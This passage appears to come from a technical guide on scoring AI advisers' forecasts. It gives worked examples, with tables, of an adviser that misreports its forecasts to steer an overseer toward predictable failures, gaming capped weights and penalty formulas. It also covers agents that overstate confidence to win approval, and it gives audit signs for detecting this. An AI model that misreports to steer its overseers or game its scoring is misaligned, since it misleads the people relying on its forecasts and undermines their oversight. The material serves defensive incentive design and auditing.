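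Training on live decisions can restore the system's incentive to influence which action the overseer takes. Suppose developers let the system produce tables, have the overseer act on them, and reinforce the tables that score best. The false table then scores 0.82 points and the honest one 0.68, so training favours the false one. Inverse-probability weighting prevents this by dividing each score by π, the probability that the overseer takes the action being scored. This cancels π from the expected score, so the system gains nothing by changing it.

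Developers can also reward steering by accident. If they train two versions on past records, try both on live outages, and keep the one with the higher unweighted score, they may keep a version that happens to steer the overseer to the backup site.

Past records contain little information about actions that people rarely took, so some live training may be necessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for cases where only the chosen option's result is visible, such as sending a message to one department and learning only whether that department was the right one. The system gives each option a probability of being right and picks one at random according to these probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus the chosen option's probability if the option was right, and minus that probability if it was wrong. On average, this adjusts the system in the same direction as training on the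 squared errors for all the options, at half the strength. The method doesn't divide by small probabilities, but the system almost never tries an option if it wrongly gives that option a probability near zero.

### Language models trained on proper scores

Several groups have trained language models this way, mostly on questions whose answers don't depend on the forecast, so their results measure accuracy and calibration but not steering.

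*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model with 14 billion parameters to forecast the answers to yes/no questions about events, using minus the squared error as the reward. The model sometimes fails to give a usable number. One version of the training gives these failures a reward of −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. Another gives them −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.50. An honest forecast of p has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is never below −0.25, so the model can't gain by leaving difficult questions blank. An overseer should likewise give a blank row no more than a forecast of 0.50 would earn.

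*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on such scores matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.70 fails three times in ten, so one failure doesn't show that the reasoning was bad.

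Using a proper scoring rule seems to matter more than which one is chosen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained on quadratic, logarithmic and other proper scores. All of them had lower squared error and better calibration than the original model. The quadratic version had the lowest squared error, and the logarithmic version had the best logarithmic score and calibration. The versions generated different amounts of text during training, which may explain some of these differences.

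The formula matters more when the model also chooses what to forecast. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, honest confidence earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving the likeliest answer and stating its true confidence.

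With a logarithmic penalty, the model could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn zero. An adviser that steers the overseer to the backup site exploits the same weakness, since failure is easy to predict.

The *Guide* says the squared error's limited range prevents this, but the size of the penalty matters too. If developers doubled the penalty, an answer with a 0.40 chance of being right would score 0.40 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, and the deliberate mistake would again score higher.

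### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues would remove the reward for steering by keeping the effects of predictions out of training. Their predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after its release may influence how developers adjust it or which version they keep. Later outcomes can enter only as ordinary data for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating the release of an answer as an action and estimating what would follow.

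Their safety argument concerns harms that no single mistake could cause. To bring one about, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few of the possible predictors at any given level of error do this, and that training has no signal that favours those few. They prove that the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most

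(largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error) × (the most that training can multiply that share).

The proof doesn't establish that either number is small. The claim that both are small rests on informal arguments, and nobody has yet measured them for a working system.

The proposal faces several objections:

- A system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training can reward this only if outcomes after release feed back into it, which their rules forbid.
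- Some forecasts come true because people believe them, so several different answers could each be right once released. In their design, separate code chooses among these answers using explicit rules that people can inspect. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to write the rules.
- Training might produce a system with hidden goals by chance. They reply that such systems are rare, and that the predictor has to state the claims behind a forecast and give each one a probability. They concede that knowledge the system can't put into words could stay hidden.
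- Developers can't easily confirm from a system's behaviour that its training met the formal conditions.

An earlier version of the proposal dealt with self-fulfilling forecasts differently. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested asking what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence.

If the approach works, the overseer can get honest forecasts for every action without a lottery, so the incentive cost is zero. The verification cost remains, because the argument explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Such mistakes can also last. If the predictor wrongly gives the backup site a 0.10 chance, the overseer never switches, so the next training data contains no switches that could correct the error.

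### How capping the weights brings back lying

An overseer who trains on live decisions with a 1% chance of a rollback has to multiply some scores by 100, which makes training noisy. Capping these weights reduces the noise but introduces bias. A little bias is an accepted trade-off in off-policy evaluation, but in a scoring scheme it can give the adviser a higher expected score for lying than for being honest.

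Suppose the overseer uses the 3% lottery but never multiplies a score by more than c. The favoured action has a 98% chance and a weight of 1.02, so the cap doesn't affect it. Each other action has a 1% chance and a weight of c instead of 100, so it counts for only c/100 of its full score.

If the adviser reports just under 0.10 for the restart and the rollback, and the true 0.10 for the switch, the overseer favours the switch. The expected score then falls to 0.68 − 2 × 0.70² = −0.30 for the restart forecast and to 0.58 − 2 × 0.60² = −0.14 for the rollback forecast.

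| Action | Contribution if honest | Contribution if lying |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.68 | −0.30 × c/100 |
| Rollback | 0.58 × c/100 | −0.14 × c/100 |
| Switch to backup site | 0.82 × c/100 | 0.82 |
| Total | 0.68 + 0.0140c | 0.82 − 0.0044c |

The adviser gains by lying if 0.14 is more than 0.0184c, which is true when the cap is below about 7.6. With a cap of 5, the adviser gains about 0.05 points per outage and the company loses an extra $6,790. The adviser can do slightly better by also raising its report for the switch to about 0.20 and reporting just under that for the other two actions, which benefits it at any cap below about 8.8.

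A cap of 10 would be safe for these three forecasts but not for others. Suppose two options have chances of 0.30 and 0.29, and the overseer takes the less promising one 1% of the time. The worse option's expected score is 0.0082 points higher because its failure is easier to predict. The adviser can make it the favourite by understating the better option's chance by a little over 0.01. With a cap of 50, the adviser gains 0.0041 points by doing this and loses about 0.0001. As the two chances get closer, the loss from lying shrinks faster than the gain, so no cap below 100 is safe for every possible table.

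The cap causes this because it makes each row's importance depend on which action looks best, which the adviser's reports determine. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves a similar result for bonuses. If an overseer takes a strictly proper score and adds a bonus that varies smoothly with the report, the total is no longer strictly proper.

The overseer can limit the weights more safely by raising the smallest exploration probability, as it would under a payment cap, or by scoring only the lottery rounds and shrinking all the scores by the same factor. Shrinking them equally keeps the honest table best, but it takes just as many outages to tell a good adviser from a lucky one. Developers should also check for automatic limits elsewhere in the training software, since clipping unusually large updates can have the same effect as a cap.

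### Advisers with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback.

Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the score. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting has that form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance how the forecast will affect the decision, but must promise to make the right deduction afterwards.

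In this model, everyone sees the weather whatever the mayor decides. In an outage, the overseer would still need the lottery and the weighted scores, and would keep the deduction separate and unweighted. If the adviser gains $15 from a rollback, the overseer deducts $15 after every rollback. This removes the adviser's interest in the decision however much it is paid per point, whereas outweighing that interest with the score alone required paying more than $1,455 a point.

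If the overseer knows each stake only to within a range $2 wide, Boutilier's results show that the adviser can gain at most $4 by lying, or $2 if the overseer always deducts the value at the same place in each range, such as the middle. Paying the adviser about $390 a point in the first case, or $195 in the second, would then be enough to stop it from reversing the order of the restart and the rollback.

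A human expert might refuse to take part if the deduction left them worse off than staying silent. Guaranteeing their participation can require paying them as much as they would get from their favourite decision. This matters less for AI developers, who can require their systems to answer.

An AI system's stake often comes from its own training. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, from May 2026, works out how far an agent will exaggerate its confidence to win approval for a task. Write p for the true chance, r for the report, q(r) for the chance of approval and R for the task's reward. The agent's payoff is

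−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × R × q(r),

where w_C and w_A are the weights that training puts on calibration and on acting alone. The payoff is highest when

r − p = (w_A ÷ 2w_C) × R × (slope of q).

Suppose w_A is a tenth of w_C, R is 1, and each extra percentage point of confidence raises the chance of approval by two points. The agent then overstates its chance of success by 0.10. If the overseer instead approves everything at or above a fixed bar, the agent lies whenever w_A × R exceeds w_C × (bar − p)². With the same weights and a bar of 0.70, it would report 0.70 for any task with a true chance of success between about 0.38 and 0.70.

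If some useful tasks fall below the bar, an agent faces a trilemma. It has to give up always choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately, or acting without asking permission.

The researchers tested the formula's predictions on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, produced up to 32 answers for each task. A program then kept the answer with the best combination of calibration and a bonus for clearing the bar. The researchers ran 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the bar and the random seed.

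Without a bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the average squared error. A bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration made the error 41% higher than with no bonus. With a bar of 0.70, about 66% of the chosen answers to tasks below the bar had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 19% when the program didn't choose. All five of the paper's predictions also held for two other open models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b.

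This is weaker evidence than the number of configurations suggests. A program that selects answers partly for meeting a threshold will favour answers that meet it. The experiment didn't train the models, so it doesn't show that training would produce the same exaggeration. It also used the probabilities of the words in each answer as its measure of confidence, because the model's stated confidence was almost always 1.00.

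Exaggeration is slow to detect from results. By the paper's formula, about 600 results are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.10 with a 5% risk of error either way.

The paper suggests two remedies. The agent can commit in advance to handing certain tasks to someone competent, if the overseer can enforce the commitment. Alternatively, a separate critic, trained only on calibration, can report the confidence instead of the agent. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and even small errors near the threshold will let some unsuitable tasks through. For the outages, one system would forecast and another would carry out the action. A critic trained on live outages would still need the lottery.

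### Auditing the lottery

The weighted scores are correct only if the overseer takes each action as often as it says it will. An auditor can check this if the overseer follows the same procedure every time:

1. Collect the adviser's table and store it where nobody can change it.
2. Log the probability of every action before the draw, along with any actions excluded in advance.
3. Draw the action using random numbers that neither the adviser nor the engineers can predict or influence.
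4. Take that action. Nobody may veto it after the draw.
5. Log the action taken and its outcome, including outcomes that nobody managed to observe.

The ban on vetoes matters because engineers will tend to veto the tests they expect to fail, which makes the results look too good. The same thing happened when the overseer switched only after a successful test of the backup site. If engineers could recognise and veto the three in ten rollbacks that would fail, an adviser that knew this would score best by forecasting 1.00 instead of 0.70. The overseer would then prefer rollbacks to restarts, and would lose $1,000 per outage if it followed that forecast when no one was vetoing the bad rollbacks. If engineers have to stop a test in an emergency, they should log the stop as a veto, because leaving the case out would bias the record in the same way.

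The auditor then adds up the logged probabilities for each action and compares the total with the number of times the overseer took it. If each of 1,000 outages has a 1% chance of a rollback, the expected number of rollbacks is ten. Three or fewer would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and 19 or more slightly less often.

This check often misses vetoes when the record is short. If engineers vetoed half the rollbacks, 1,000 outages would contain five rollbacks on average, and the auditor would see three or fewer only about a quarter of the time. Over 4,000 outages, the expected number without vetoes is 40, and there would be 25 or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. If engineers vetoed half, the number would be that low about 89% of the time.

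The auditor can also look for steering by asking for the same table twice, once when the overseer will take the action that looks best and once when a lottery with fixed odds will determine the action. Honest forecasts should be the same both times, unless reading them changes how the engineers carry out the action.

| Sign of failure | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| The overseer took an action much less often than the log implies | Someone is vetoing draws, or the logged probabilities are wrong |
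| Tests of an action are missing for one type of fault | Engineers are making exceptions without logging them |
| The adviser's score rises while outages cost more | The adviser is steering the overseer towards predictable failures |
| Forecasts are accurate for the favoured action but not for tested ones | A cap or other limit is reducing the weight of rare tests, or the adviser has seen too few of them |
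| Forecasts bunch just above the bar for approval | The adviser gains something from approval |
| Forecasts for rarely tested actions drift towards 0.50 | The adviser is avoiding risk, or it lacks evidence about those actions |
| The table changes when a lottery will choose the action | The adviser is trying to influence the decision |
| Forecasts match the monitoring system but customers still report failures | The adviser is predicting or influencing the measurement instead of the real outcome |
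| A few tests account for most of the total score | The effective sample size is too small to judge the adviser |
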